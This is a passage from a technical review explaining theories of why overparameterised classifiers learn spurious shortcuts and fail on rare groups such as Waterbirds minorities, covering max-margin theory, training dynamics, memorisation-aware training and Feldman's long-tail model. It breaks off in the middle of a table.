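for a chosen constant $\gamma$. The proof uses $\gamma^2 = 0.9$. Since the maximum-margin classifier needs a correct score of at least 1 on every training example, a memorised example is one whose own noise supplies at least about 0.9 in one direction.

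### Why smaller weights mean less memorisation

The maximum-margin classifier is, up to scale, the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Since the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, the squared size of the weights is approximately

$$\|w\|^2 \approx w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \sum_i \left(\alpha^{(i)}\right)^2.$$

Every memorised example adds to the last term. In slides accompanying the paper, Sagawa and colleagues summarise the argument as a choice between learning the shortcut, which means few memorised examples and a weight vector with a low norm (length), $\|w\|$, and learning the core feature, which means many memorised examples and a high norm. Two propositions formalise this comparison.

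Proposition 1 concerns perfect fits that ignore the core feature. If the shortcut has little enough noise, there is one with

$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. The proof constructs it. Under the conditions of the theorem, every training point's shortcut value is, with high probability, within 0.2 of its attribute. A shortcut weight of 1.3125 therefore gives each majority point a correct score of at least 1.3125 × 0.8 = 1.05, with nothing memorised. The same weight can push a minority point's score as far as 1.3125 × 1.2 = 1.575 in the wrong direction. To correct this, the noise has to supply about 2.6, which leaves a correct score just over 1. Each minority point then adds 2.61², or about 6.8, divided by $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, to the squared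 norm. The majority can grow without adding anything.

Proposition 2 concerns perfect fits that ignore the shortcut. With high probability, all of them satisfy

$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole training set and $\gamma_3$ is another constant. When the core noise has a standard deviation of 1 or more, at least 16% of points have a core feature with the wrong sign. A larger core weight only makes their scores worse, so noise has to correct them. The number of such points grows with the whole training set, whichever groups they belong to.

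When the minority is a small enough part of the data, the shortcut fit has the smaller norm.

### Theorem 1

Comparing two extreme kinds of fit does not settle what the maximum-margin classifier does, because it can use both features. The full theorem covers this. It states that the maximum-margin classifier has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3 if there are enough noise features and the data meet these conditions:

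- The majority share is at least $1 - 1/2001$, and there are at least 100 minority examples.
- The core noise has variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$.
- The shortcut noise has variance $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le 1/(16 \log 100\,n_{\text{maj}})$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples.
- The noise features satisfy $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.

An error of 2/3 is worse than guessing. For comparison, the theorem also covers a model with no noise features, trained with reweighting on unlimited data. The data have a majority share of exactly $1 - 1/2001$, a core variance of 1 and a noiseless shortcut, and the model's worst-group error is below 1/4.

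The proof first limits how many majority examples the maximum-margin classifier can memorise. The classifier's norm can be no larger than that of the shortcut fit in Proposition 1, whose squared norm is about 6.8 per minority example (in units of $1/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$). Each memorised majority example adds at least about 0.81 (0.9²) to the squared norm, so the classifier can memorise at most about 8.4 majority examples for each minority example. With 2,000 times as many majority examples as minority examples, the classifier can memorise fewer than 1 in 200 majority examples.

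The second step shows that a classifier relying on the core feature would have to memorise a much larger share of the majority examples than this, because the core feature is noisy. The learned classifier therefore has to give the shortcut a large weight to fit the majority. On minority examples, that weight pushes predictions towards the wrong label, and the error there is at least 2/3.

Ordinary datasets are far from meeting these conditions. Minority examples can make up at most 1 in 2,001 of the training set, but in Waterbirds they make up 5%, a hundred times the limit. There must also be at least 100 of them, so the training set must have at least 200,100 examples, and at that size the standard deviation of the shortcut noise can be no more than about 0.06. The proof also requires the overlap between any two noise vectors to be at most $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/n^6$. A typical overlap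 is $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/\sqrt{N}$, so the data must have more than $n^{12}$ noise features, or over $10^{63}$ for the smallest training set allowed.

Much of this comes from the method of proof. The simulation showed the same pattern with a 10% minority, and Sagawa and colleagues found that the linear and random-feature models had similar worst-group errors once both were large. The theorem shows that the mechanism can produce below-chance accuracy, but its thresholds do not indicate where the problem starts in practice.

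### A worked example

With 1,000 training points, a noiseless shortcut and core noise with a standard deviation of 1, the core feature has the wrong sign for about 159 points (15.9%). A classifier based on the core feature has to memorise those points, while one based on the shortcut has to memorise the minority points. The shortcut therefore leaves fewer points to memorise if the minority has 50 points, but more if it has 200.

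Counting points in this way ignores how strongly each one must be memorised. A point whose core feature is only just on the wrong side needs a correction of little more than 1, while a minority point that the shortcut firmly misclassifies needs nearly 2, and each correction counts by its square. Some points with the correct sign also need a small correction, because their scores are below 1.

The costs are easy to calculate if $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 1$ and the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal. Let $q$ be the minority share and $u$ the weight on the shortcut. Majority points need a further $1-u$ from noise and minority points need $1+u$, so the total cost is about

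$$n\left[(1-q)(1-u)^2 + q(1+u)^2\right].$$

The minimum is $4q(1-q)\,n$, at $u = 1 - 2q$. The corresponding minimum for the core feature has no such simple formula, but numerically it is about 460.

| | 50 minority points | 200 minority points |
|---|---|---|
| Points to memorise, shortcut only | 50 | 200 |
| Points to memorise, core feature only | 159 | 159 |
| Squared norm, shortcut only | 190 | 640 |
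| Squared norm, core feature only | 460 | 460 |
| Squared norm, best use of both | 140 | 340 |
| Error on new minority points, best use of both | 79% | 39% |

In both cases, the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorise also gives the smaller norm. However, the norms are equal at about 133 minority points, while the counts are equal at 159, because memorising each minority point adds a lot to the norm.

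The maximum-margin classifier uses both features in the combination that gives the largest margin, and it shifts gradually from the shortcut to the core feature as the number of minority points grows. With 50 minority points, its weight on the shortcut is nearly twice its weight on the core feature, and it misclassifies 79% of new minority points. With 200, it relies more on the core feature, but its error on new minority points is 39%, still well above the 16% that the core feature alone would give.

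On the same data, memorisation explains most of the failure of large reweighted models but only a small part of the failure of ERM. With no noise features and plenty of data, ERM would still get 68% of new minority points wrong at a minority share of 5%, and 38% at a share of 20%, because the shortcut helps average accuracy. Adding the capacity to memorise raises these errors to 79% and 39%. With reweighting, the model without noise features would ignore the shortcut and get only 16% wrong at both shares.

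### When the core feature is always right

In Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so a shortcut adds no information for anyone who can recognise the bird. Sagawa and colleagues assumed that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, but acknowledged that this need not hold. They suggested that a model might favour the shortcut even over an accurate core feature, because using the core feature takes a more complex classifier, for instance one with larger weights.

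*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines this case, starting with an example in which the argument fails. The core feature equals the label exactly, the shortcut is a single number that usually has the same sign as the label, and there are only four kinds of point. The maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, however rare the minority is, because a core weight of 1 meets the margin for every point and minority points need at least that much.

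Real core features are harder to separate. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to random features of handwritten digits, the norm of the weights grew with the number of training examples. They did not prove that the norm must grow, but suspected that larger datasets contain more of the difficult examples. When the norm does grow, fitting a small minority with the core features takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set with them. The perfect fit with the smallest weights therefore uses the shortcut for most of the majority and the core features mainly for the minority.

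Let $\|w_{\min}\|$ be the smallest norm that fits the minority using core features alone, $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ the smallest that fits the whole training set in this way, and $r$ the first divided by the second. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If the minority needs only 1% of the norm that the whole dataset needs, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. If the minority needs nearly as large a norm as the whole dataset, the upper bound forces the shortcut's weight towards zero. In the digit experiment, the maximum-margin classifier's accuracy on images with a reversed shortcut fell steadily as the shortcut became more reliable in training.

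This theorem does not require core noise or a specific majority share. The explanation also changes slightly, because the classifier keeps the total size of its weights small, and memorising fewer noisy examples is only one way to do that.

A second result shows that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when another input would leave it nothing to memorise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied data in which one input equals the label. Another input, the shortcut, matches the label only 90% of the time but is ten times as large. The remaining 298 inputs are noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 points for up to 50,000 passes, and it fitted the training data perfectly. On new points, it was right about 30% of the time where the shortcut was wrong and about 90% of the time where the shortcut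 was right.

The shortcut adds less to the norm than the core feature because its scale is larger. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 changes the score by 1 and adds only 0.01 to the squared norm. The core feature needs a weight of 1 to do the same, which adds 1. The model can then use noise to fit the $k$ exceptions with little increase in the norm, because each noise vector is long. Adding the exceptions' noise vectors to the weights raises their scores in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, while the effect on other points grows only with $\sqrt{d}$.

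Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if fewer than a tenth of the training points are exceptions, $d$ is large enough relative to $k$, and the shortcut is large enough relative to $\sqrt{d/k}$. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%. The result also holds with fewer inputs than training points, as in their experiment, so the classifier need not be overparameterised.

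Here the maximum-margin classifier memorises exceptions, although another classifier could fit the training data perfectly without memorising any. Having the smallest weights therefore does not always mean memorising the fewest examples. It does in the 2020 model because the core feature and the shortcut have the same scale there and differ only in their noise.

Another theorem in the same paper supports the idea that the preference for a large margin causes the reliance on the shortcut. If a linear classifier with fewer inputs than training points gives every training example exactly the same correct score, it must use only the core feature. The maximum-margin classifier must give each example a score of at least 1, but some scores can be much higher. Majority points can therefore get high scores from the shortcut, while noise raises the exceptions' scores just enough to reach 1.

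### Shortcuts no stronger than the core feature

Theorem 1 also assumes a shortcut with much less noise than the core feature. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) removes this condition. In its data, both features have the same amount of noise, and the shortcut's signal is no stronger than the core feature's. The paper proves a lower bound on the worst-group error that rises with the ratio of majority to minority examples and with the strength of the shortcut. If the two signals are equally strong and the imbalance grows fast enough with the number of inputs, the error never falls below a fixed level, however large the model.

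The bound covers ordinary training with the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss once the classifier has separated the classes. But it requires the number of inputs to exceed a constant times $n^2 \log n$, which is about 195 million for a training set the size of Waterbirds. Behnia and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof. They also analysed an existing alternative loss that scales the scores separately for each group. They proved that, with suitable settings, this loss makes the worst-group error shrink towards zero under the same conditions. A classifier that fits imbalanced data perfectly can therefore do well on rare groups if training aims for larger margins on them.

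Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) give a more pessimistic result in *Malign Overfitting*. Their theorem applies to any method that returns a linear classifier with a positive margin on all its training data, whether or not it maximises the margin. The data come from two sources, such as two hospitals, that differ in how the shortcut relates to the label. In some settings, every such classifier has, with high probability, an error of at least 1/2 for some strength or direction of the shortcut. A method that does not require a perfect fit can get the error as low as desired in the same settings.

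A perfect fit that ignores the shortcut exists there, but with so many inputs and so few examples, no method can reliably tell it from the other perfect fits. This version of the problem does not depend on a preference for small weights or for less memorisation.

The result is consistent with that of Behnia and colleagues because the two papers consider different ranges of signal strength and imbalance. Wald and colleagues' guarantee can hold even with equal amounts of data from both sources if the core signal is sufficiently weaker than the shortcut and the shortcut is almost uninformative in the second source. If the two signals are similarly strong and the shortcut may be fully reversed in the second source, the guarantee again needs extreme imbalance. Even at the largest margin the theorem allows, the second source can supply only about one example for every 4,600 from the first.

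### Regression and neural networks

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) reports a similar role for small weights in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. It studies linear models trained by ERM on data whose target depends only on the core feature and random noise. With more examples than input dimensions and no penalty on large weights, the model's expected reliance on the shortcut is zero. Adding a penalty makes the model use the shortcut. The penalty that gives the best accuracy on ordinary test data lies in a range where this reliance grows with the penalty.

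They also proved that a large random-feature model behaves like a linear model with an added penalty, so the preference for small weights has an effect even without an explicit penalty. The lack of shortcut use when there is no penalty is consistent with Puli and colleagues' result on equal scores. Squared error penalises predictions that are too high as well as too low, so using the shortcut to push majority predictions beyond their targets does not reduce a regression model's loss.

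In theory, larger models do not always harm minority groups. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, proved that overparameterisation always improves minority performance for random-feature regression when the correct relation between input and target differs between the majority and the minority. In the 2020 model, by contrast, a single rule based on the core feature works equally well for both groups, but the classifier may learn the shortcut instead.

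There is less theory for neural networks. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analysed a small convolutional network trained by gradient descent. Each input contains a clear class feature and a patch of noise, but the noise has a different structure in each class. Memorising the details of one training example can therefore help with unusual new examples of the same class, which is impossible when all noise vectors are nearly orthogonal. How much it helps class $k$ against another class $j$ depends on the ratio

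$$\frac{|S_k|\,\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2}{|S_j|\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2},$$

where $|S_k|$ and $|S_j|$ are the numbers of training examples in the two classes and the other factors measure how similar the noise is within class $k$ and between the classes. As class $j$ grows, the ratio falls and the guarantee for unusual members of class $k$ gets weaker, because what the network memorises about the larger class drowns out what it memorises about the smaller one. If this ratio and a similar one for the clear feature are both small enough, the error cannot fall below a fixed level.

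Xu and Chen offer this as an explanation of why subsampling the majority helped in the 2020 experiments. But their model has classes of different sizes and no shortcut, so it shows a separate way a large majority can harm a minority. It does not confirm that networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts leave fewer examples to memorise.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network in which the shortcut is a linear function of the input and the core feature is a quadratic one, which is harder to learn. The paper proves that an easier shortcut delays the learning of the core feature. In its experiments, the network kept using the shortcut even after it had learned the core feature. The shortcut has an advantage in this model because the network learns it quickly, and the proof does not consider the number of examples left to memorise.

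## Second view: training stops before it learns the harder feature

In the second explanation, gradient descent learns an easy shortcut first, which quickly lowers the loss on the majority. The few examples that contradict the shortcut still have a high loss, but a large model can remove that loss by memorising them. The total loss is then close to zero, so there is almost no gradient left to push the model towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues made this argument in 2025, building on work from 2020 and 2023.

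Under the logistic loss, an example's gradient shrinks as its score for the correct label rises. At a score of $s$, the gradient is scaled by $1/(1+e^{s})$, which is 0.5 at a score of 0 and about 0.007, or one seventy-fifth as much, at a score of 5. This factor is the same whether the score comes from the bird, the background or a memorised detail of one photograph.

### Training with and without noise

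Bayat and colleagues demonstrate the argument on artificial data much like the data in Sagawa and colleagues' theorem, with a label $y$, an attribute $a$ and inputs in three parts:

$$x = (x_y,\; \gamma x_a,\; \epsilon).$$

Here $x_y$ is the core feature, $x_a$ is the shortcut, and $\epsilon$ is a list of $d$ noise inputs with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The factor $\gamma$ makes the shortcut larger, so gradient descent learns it faster. In the simulation, $\gamma$ is 5 and the attribute matches the label in 90% of the training examples. In the test data, the attribute and the label are unrelated.

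When a linear classifier's weights start at zero, every example initially has equal weight in the gradient. The core feature's contribution to the score for the correct label grows at a rate of 0.5. The shortcut's contribution grows at $0.5 \times \gamma^2 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 10$ on majority examples and falls at the same rate on minority examples. The shortcut's contribution therefore changes twenty times as fast, even though the core feature predicts the label better.

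The rest of training depends on the noise. Without noise, the classifier first reaches nearly perfect accuracy on the majority. The gradient then comes mostly from misclassified minority examples, which raise the weight on the core feature and lower the weight on the shortcut. The classifier ends up classifying new examples from both groups correctly.

With noise, training starts in the same way, but the minority examples also increase the weights on their own noise. The classifier uses that noise to memorise them, and the training loss goes to zero before the classifier relies mainly on the core feature. Accuracy on new minority examples stays low, and in a variant with two shortcuts it stays at the level of random guessing.

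A minority example's correct score shows why noise makes the difference. If $w_y$, $w_a$ and $w_\epsilon$ are the weights on the three parts, and the core feature and shortcut are exact, the score is

$$w_y - \gamma w_a + y\,(w_\epsilon \cdot \epsilon).$$

Without the last term, a classifier can fit the minority training examples only if the core feature outweighs the shortcut, and any such classifier will also be right on new minority examples. With the last term, it can fit the training examples while the shortcut still outweighs the core feature. The term no longer helps on a new example because the noise is different.

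### Theorem 2.2

Bayat and colleagues also state a theorem about a linear classifier trained by ERM with weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights. The number of training examples $n$ grows without limit, and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The shortcut must match the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. The theorem has three parts:

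- **Training accuracy:** the classifier labels every training example correctly.
- **Without noise** ($\sigma_\epsilon \to 0$): the probability that it labels a new example correctly tends to 1.
- **With noise** ($\sigma_\epsilon$ stays above some fixed level): the probability that it labels a new example according to the shortcut, $\hat{y}(x) = a$, tends to 1.

The last part has two further conditions. The number of noise inputs must be much larger than $\log n$, which makes different examples' noise nearly orthogonal. The shortcut must also be large enough:

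$$\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m},$$

where $m$ is the number of majority examples. Squaring both sides gives $\gamma^2 m \gg \sigma_\epsilon^2 d$. The left side measures how hard the whole majority pushes an example's score through the shortcut, and the right side how hard the example pushes its own score through its noise.

If the classifier labels every new example by the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, as nearly happened in Delzer and Bender's brightness task. On this view, we would also expect the higher scores they found when the shortcut was gender, which is harder to learn than brightness. The 60% that Sagawa and colleagues measured on Waterbirds is far from the theorem's limit.

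The theorem supports the argument about speed less than the simulation does. Its proof assumes that the core feature and the shortcut are noiseless, and derives the best weights as the penalty vanishes. It does not track the weights during training, so it cannot show that the classifier reaches those weights because it learned the shortcut first.

The proof also covers less than the theorem states. Its last step applies the maximum-margin theorem of Puli and colleagues, which requires the minority to be less than a tenth of the training set and the number of noise inputs to be at least a constant times $k \log 3n$, where $k$ is the number of minority examples. When the minority is large, this minimum is far more than $\log n$. The difference matters because a linear classifier cannot memorise many more examples than it has noise inputs.

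### Majority and minority margins early in training

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, do follow the weights, though only at the start. They analyse an extremely wide neural network, for which the equations of training become simple, and assume that separate parts of it process the core feature and the shortcut. The strengths of the two features are $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$, and $\alpha$ is the majority's share of the data. Here a margin means an example's correct score, averaged over random starting weights. All margins start at zero and initially change at the rates

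$$\text{majority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta^c + \beta^s(2\alpha-1)\right], \qquad \text{minority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta^c - \beta^s(2\alpha-1)\right].$$

If $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$, the majority's margin becomes positive and the minority's becomes negative, so the network gets worse on the minority while it improves on the majority. Bayat and colleagues' simulation corresponds to $\beta^c = 1$, $\beta^s = \gamma^2 = 25$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, which gives initial rates of 10.5 for the majority and −9.5 for the minority.

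Fazla and Hashemi also estimate how these rates change. The growth of the majority's margin always slows as training goes on. The fall in the minority's margin can also slow if the shortcut is strong enough, and their formula implies that it begins to slow immediately whenever the shortcut leads at the start. The analysis leaves out example-specific noise, so it cannot show whether the minority's margin recovers through the core feature or through memorisation.

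In a second version of the model, the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut vary between examples. A minority example's margin falls only if its shortcut is strong enough relative to its core feature. For example, a network could learn a clearly visible waterbird against a nondescript forest from the start, while getting steadily worse on a half-hidden waterbird against an obvious forest.

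They also trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and tracked its average output for landbirds on land when given the full photograph, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. This confirms on a standard benchmark that the network learns the background before the bird, although only for a majority group.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* follows training further. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, are equal. Neither input alone predicts the label. A third input is the shortcut. The network trains on new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise any. At the end of the training period the proof covers, its accuracy still tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as the number of inputs grows. Without the shortcut, the network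 could have learned the core feature from that many examples.

The network's reliance on the shortcut first grows exponentially. Once the network classifies the majority examples with large margins, all learning slows down, and the core feature stays suppressed. The theorem requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays constant, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature, much as it does in Bayat and colleagues' simulation without noise.

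A network that has learned only the shortcut would also fail on minority examples in the training set. A quickly learned shortcut can therefore explain low accuracy on new minority examples without memorisation, but not perfect accuracy on the training examples. Memorisation explains that perfect accuracy, and also why longer training may not help.

### Simplicity bias

The idea that networks learn easy features first is older. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. One of their datasets had 50 input features, each of which determined the label perfectly on its own. A single threshold on the first feature separated the classes, while in each of the other 49 the two classes alternated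 in five bands.

The networks used only the first, simple input. Shuffling its values between examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the other inputs had no effect. The networks could learn the banded inputs, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple one.

Shah and colleagues found the same with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

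These features all agreed in training, so there were no exceptions to memorise. Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of rare groups. The simple input now predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex input, which had seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. The networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy in training but only about 95% on new examples, and shuffling the simple input reduced them to guessing again. They had apparently memorised most of the exceptions individually and learned nothing from them about the complex features.

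Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and does not explain why a network fails to learn more predictive features later. Shah and colleagues' theorem covers only a fixed number of steps, but their experiments ran longer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that, on similar images of digits and photographs, longer training did not raise accuracy on test images that broke the training pattern. The paper suggests that once simple features fit the training set perfectly, the network effectively forgets the others. Bayat and colleagues answer that when the simple features do not quite fit the whole training set, memorisation removes the remaining loss.

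### Slow correction of an early mistake

In 2020, Nagarajan and colleagues separated two causes of shortcut learning. They argue that the first, geometric skew, arises because fitting a small minority takes smaller weights than fitting the whole training set. The second, statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time.

They studied the second cause on data where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, as in their four-point example. The shortcut is either $B$ or $-B$ and has the label's sign with probability $p$. At the start, the average push on the shortcut's weight is proportional to $(2p-1)B$, so gradient descent picks up the correlation immediately. Later steps could undo this, but by then the loss is small and so are the steps. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's contribution, $R(t)$, satisfies

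$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right) \;\le\; R(t) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

after training for time $t$. Both bounds are zero when $p = 0.5$ and rise with $p$. The dependence on $\ln t$ means that halving a bound takes the square of the time, for example a million steps instead of a thousand.

To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues used data with statistical skew but no geometric skew. They made two copies of a set of images, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it, then duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large as the second. Duplication changes how much each group influences training, but not which classifier has the maximum margin. For both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the imbalanced data were more vulnerable to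 changes in the shortcut than networks trained on the two equal copies.

Statistical skew alone cannot produce the whole failure. In the four-point example, a classifier that fits every point makes no errors at test time unless the shortcut becomes stronger. A perfect fit can fail on new minority examples only if something lets the classifier treat the minority training examples individually, as in Bayat and colleagues' simulation.

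### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the loss. If the model learns the shortcut instead of the core feature because the shortcut reduces the majority's loss so quickly, removing that advantage should make the model learn the core feature. Their method, memorisation-aware training (MAT), first estimates how a model would label each training example if it had not been trained on that example. Two auxiliary networks each train on half of the data, in a way that encourages reliance on shortcuts, then predict labels for the other half.

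These held-out predictions are converted into probabilities $p^{\text{ho}}$ that match how often each label is actually correct when the auxiliary networks make that prediction. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i; w) + \log p^{\text{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f$ gives the model's scores for each label, known as logits, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

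Suppose the held-out predictions for Waterbirds depend only on the background, which matches the label 95% of the time. For a waterbird on land, they then give the correct label a probability of 5%. The shift puts the correct label 2.94 points behind the wrong one, since $\log(0.05/0.95) = -2.94$, and the model has to make up the difference. For a waterbird on water, the correct label starts 2.94 points ahead.

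Before the model has learned anything, each mismatched photograph therefore pushes with a strength of 0.95 and each matched one with only 0.05. Under MAT, the net push towards the background is $0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0$, while the pushes towards the bird all point the same way and add up to 0.095. Under ERM, the background would get 0.45 and the bird 0.5, before allowing for how much faster the background is to learn.

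MAT raised worst-group test accuracy on all four datasets that Bayat and colleagues tried:

| Dataset | ERM, group labels in validation | MAT, group labels in validation | ERM, no group labels | MAT, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 66.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 54.3% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 68.1% |

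The gain on CelebA is 43 points, but some of it reflects a weak baseline, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% with heavily tuned ERM. Other methods that give more weight to difficult examples also do well. One inferred groups from the same kind of held-out mistakes, then minimised the worst group's loss, reaching 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA without group labels. These results show that held-out mistakes help find neglected examples, but not that MAT works specifically by restoring the incentive to learn the core feature.

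The shift also has a fixed size, so it matters less as the model's scores grow. At high scores, it has almost the same effect as reweighting, which does not change a linear classifier's final fit. Bayat and colleagues show in a small example that a shift can change the final classifier, but the shift in that example grows with the weights. In the benchmark experiments, they stopped training when worst-group validation accuracy was highest, which may partly explain why MAT succeeds.

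More direct evidence of memorisation comes from self-influence, the difference that including an example in the training set makes to the model's confidence in its label:

$$\hat{p}_{D}(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{p}_{D \setminus i}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $D$ is the training set and $D \setminus i$ is the same set without example $i$. Retraining without each example in turn would be too expensive, so Bayat and colleagues used an approximation. With ERM on Waterbirds, minority examples had higher self-influence than majority examples. With MAT, scores were lower overall and similar across groups.

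This view predicts the pattern seen under ERM. But an example with few others like it would have high self-influence whatever the model learned first, so the scores are stronger evidence that memorisation occurs than of why it occurs.

### Penalising large margins

Puli and colleagues changed the loss for a different reason, to counter the preference for large margins. Their alternative losses fall until an example's score reaches a target and rise beyond it, so pushing the majority's scores past the target doesn't reduce the loss. The simplest adds a penalty proportional to the square of the score.

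With group labels for validation, this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA. Without group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 57.5% to 70.3% on CelebA. Each figure is a mean of only two runs.

The penalty came from the theory of gradient starvation, in which learning one feature first deprives the others of gradient. Bayat and colleagues make a similar argument. Puli and colleagues reject the theory as an explanation of their linear example because the data violate one of its assumptions, yet the penalty still works there.

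The analysis by Puli and colleagues may also explain why tuning affects ERM so much. On CelebA, a large step size with strong weight decay beat another combination by 20 points. The best model came from the 13th pass through the data, when the loss was still about 0.4 and similar for both groups. They suggest that these settings make training too unstable for the majority's margins to grow very large. Stopping early helped in this case because the network had not yet driven its loss to zero.

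### An experiment to separate speed from memorisation

In the model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed in 2020, the classifier relies on the shortcut because the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature and so leaves fewer examples to memorise. In the second view, the network relies on the shortcut because it is faster to learn, even if it is as noisy as the core feature or noisier. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, relied on the noisy simple input even though this left about 5% of the examples to memorise and relying on any of the complex inputs would have left none.

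This does not rule out a preference for small weights, since a boundary with seven bands may need larger weights than a straight one. Linear models cannot separate the two explanations either, because enlarging a feature both speeds up its learning and reduces the weight it needs.

Researchers could test the two explanations by having a network learn the core feature first. They would train it on birds with the backgrounds removed until it classified them confidently, then continue by ERM on the ordinary Waterbirds photographs. A second network would train on the ordinary photographs from the beginning. If the order of learning determines which feature a network relies on, the first network should stay accurate on new minority examples, because its loss would already be low and neither the background nor memorisation could reduce it much. If training favours the fit with the smallest weights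 wherever it starts, as Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, the first network should gradually come to rely on the background.

A short run would make the first outcome more likely under either explanation, because convergence to the maximum margin is slow. The experiment should therefore begin with a linear classifier on artificial data, where researchers can calculate the maximum-margin solution directly and check whether both runs are moving towards it.

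## Third view: rare groups have too few examples

A model may also do badly on a rare group without using a shortcut, because it has seen too few members to learn what they have in common. It can then only guess at new members that resemble none of its training examples, and no learner can do better than memorise the few examples it has. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical model of this situation in which failing to fit rare examples provably raises the error on new data.

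### Many small subpopulations

Feldman's model divides the data into many subpopulations, much finer than the four groups in Waterbirds. Bird photographs, for example, could be divided by species, viewing angle and conditions. All members of a subpopulation have the same label, but that label may be hard to infer from other subpopulations. The learner does not know how common each subpopulation is. The frequencies are long-tailed, meaning that many subpopulations are rare but together make up a large share of the data.

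Suppose a subpopulation has frequency $1/n$, so that a training set of $n$ examples contains one member on average. The chances that the training set contains no members, or exactly one, are

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37, \qquad n\cdot\tfrac{1}{n}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \approx 0.37.$$

That leaves a chance of about 26% of two or more.

If the subpopulation is missing from the training set, the learner has to guess the label of every new member, which gives 50% accuracy with two equally likely labels. This does not affect training accuracy, because there is no training example to get wrong. If the subpopulation appears once, the learner can fit that example only by memorising it, which may also give the right label for similar new examples. If it appears several times, the learner can work out the label of any one member from the others.

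The table extends this calculation to rarer and more common subpopulations. It assumes that the two labels are equally likely and that fitting one example is enough to classify the whole subpopulation correctly. The last column shows what happens if the learner guesses whenever it has seen only one example from a subpopulation.

| Average number of training examples | Missing | Seen once | Seen more than once | Test accuracy, everything fitted | Test accuracy, guessing if seen once |
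|---|---|---|---|---|---|
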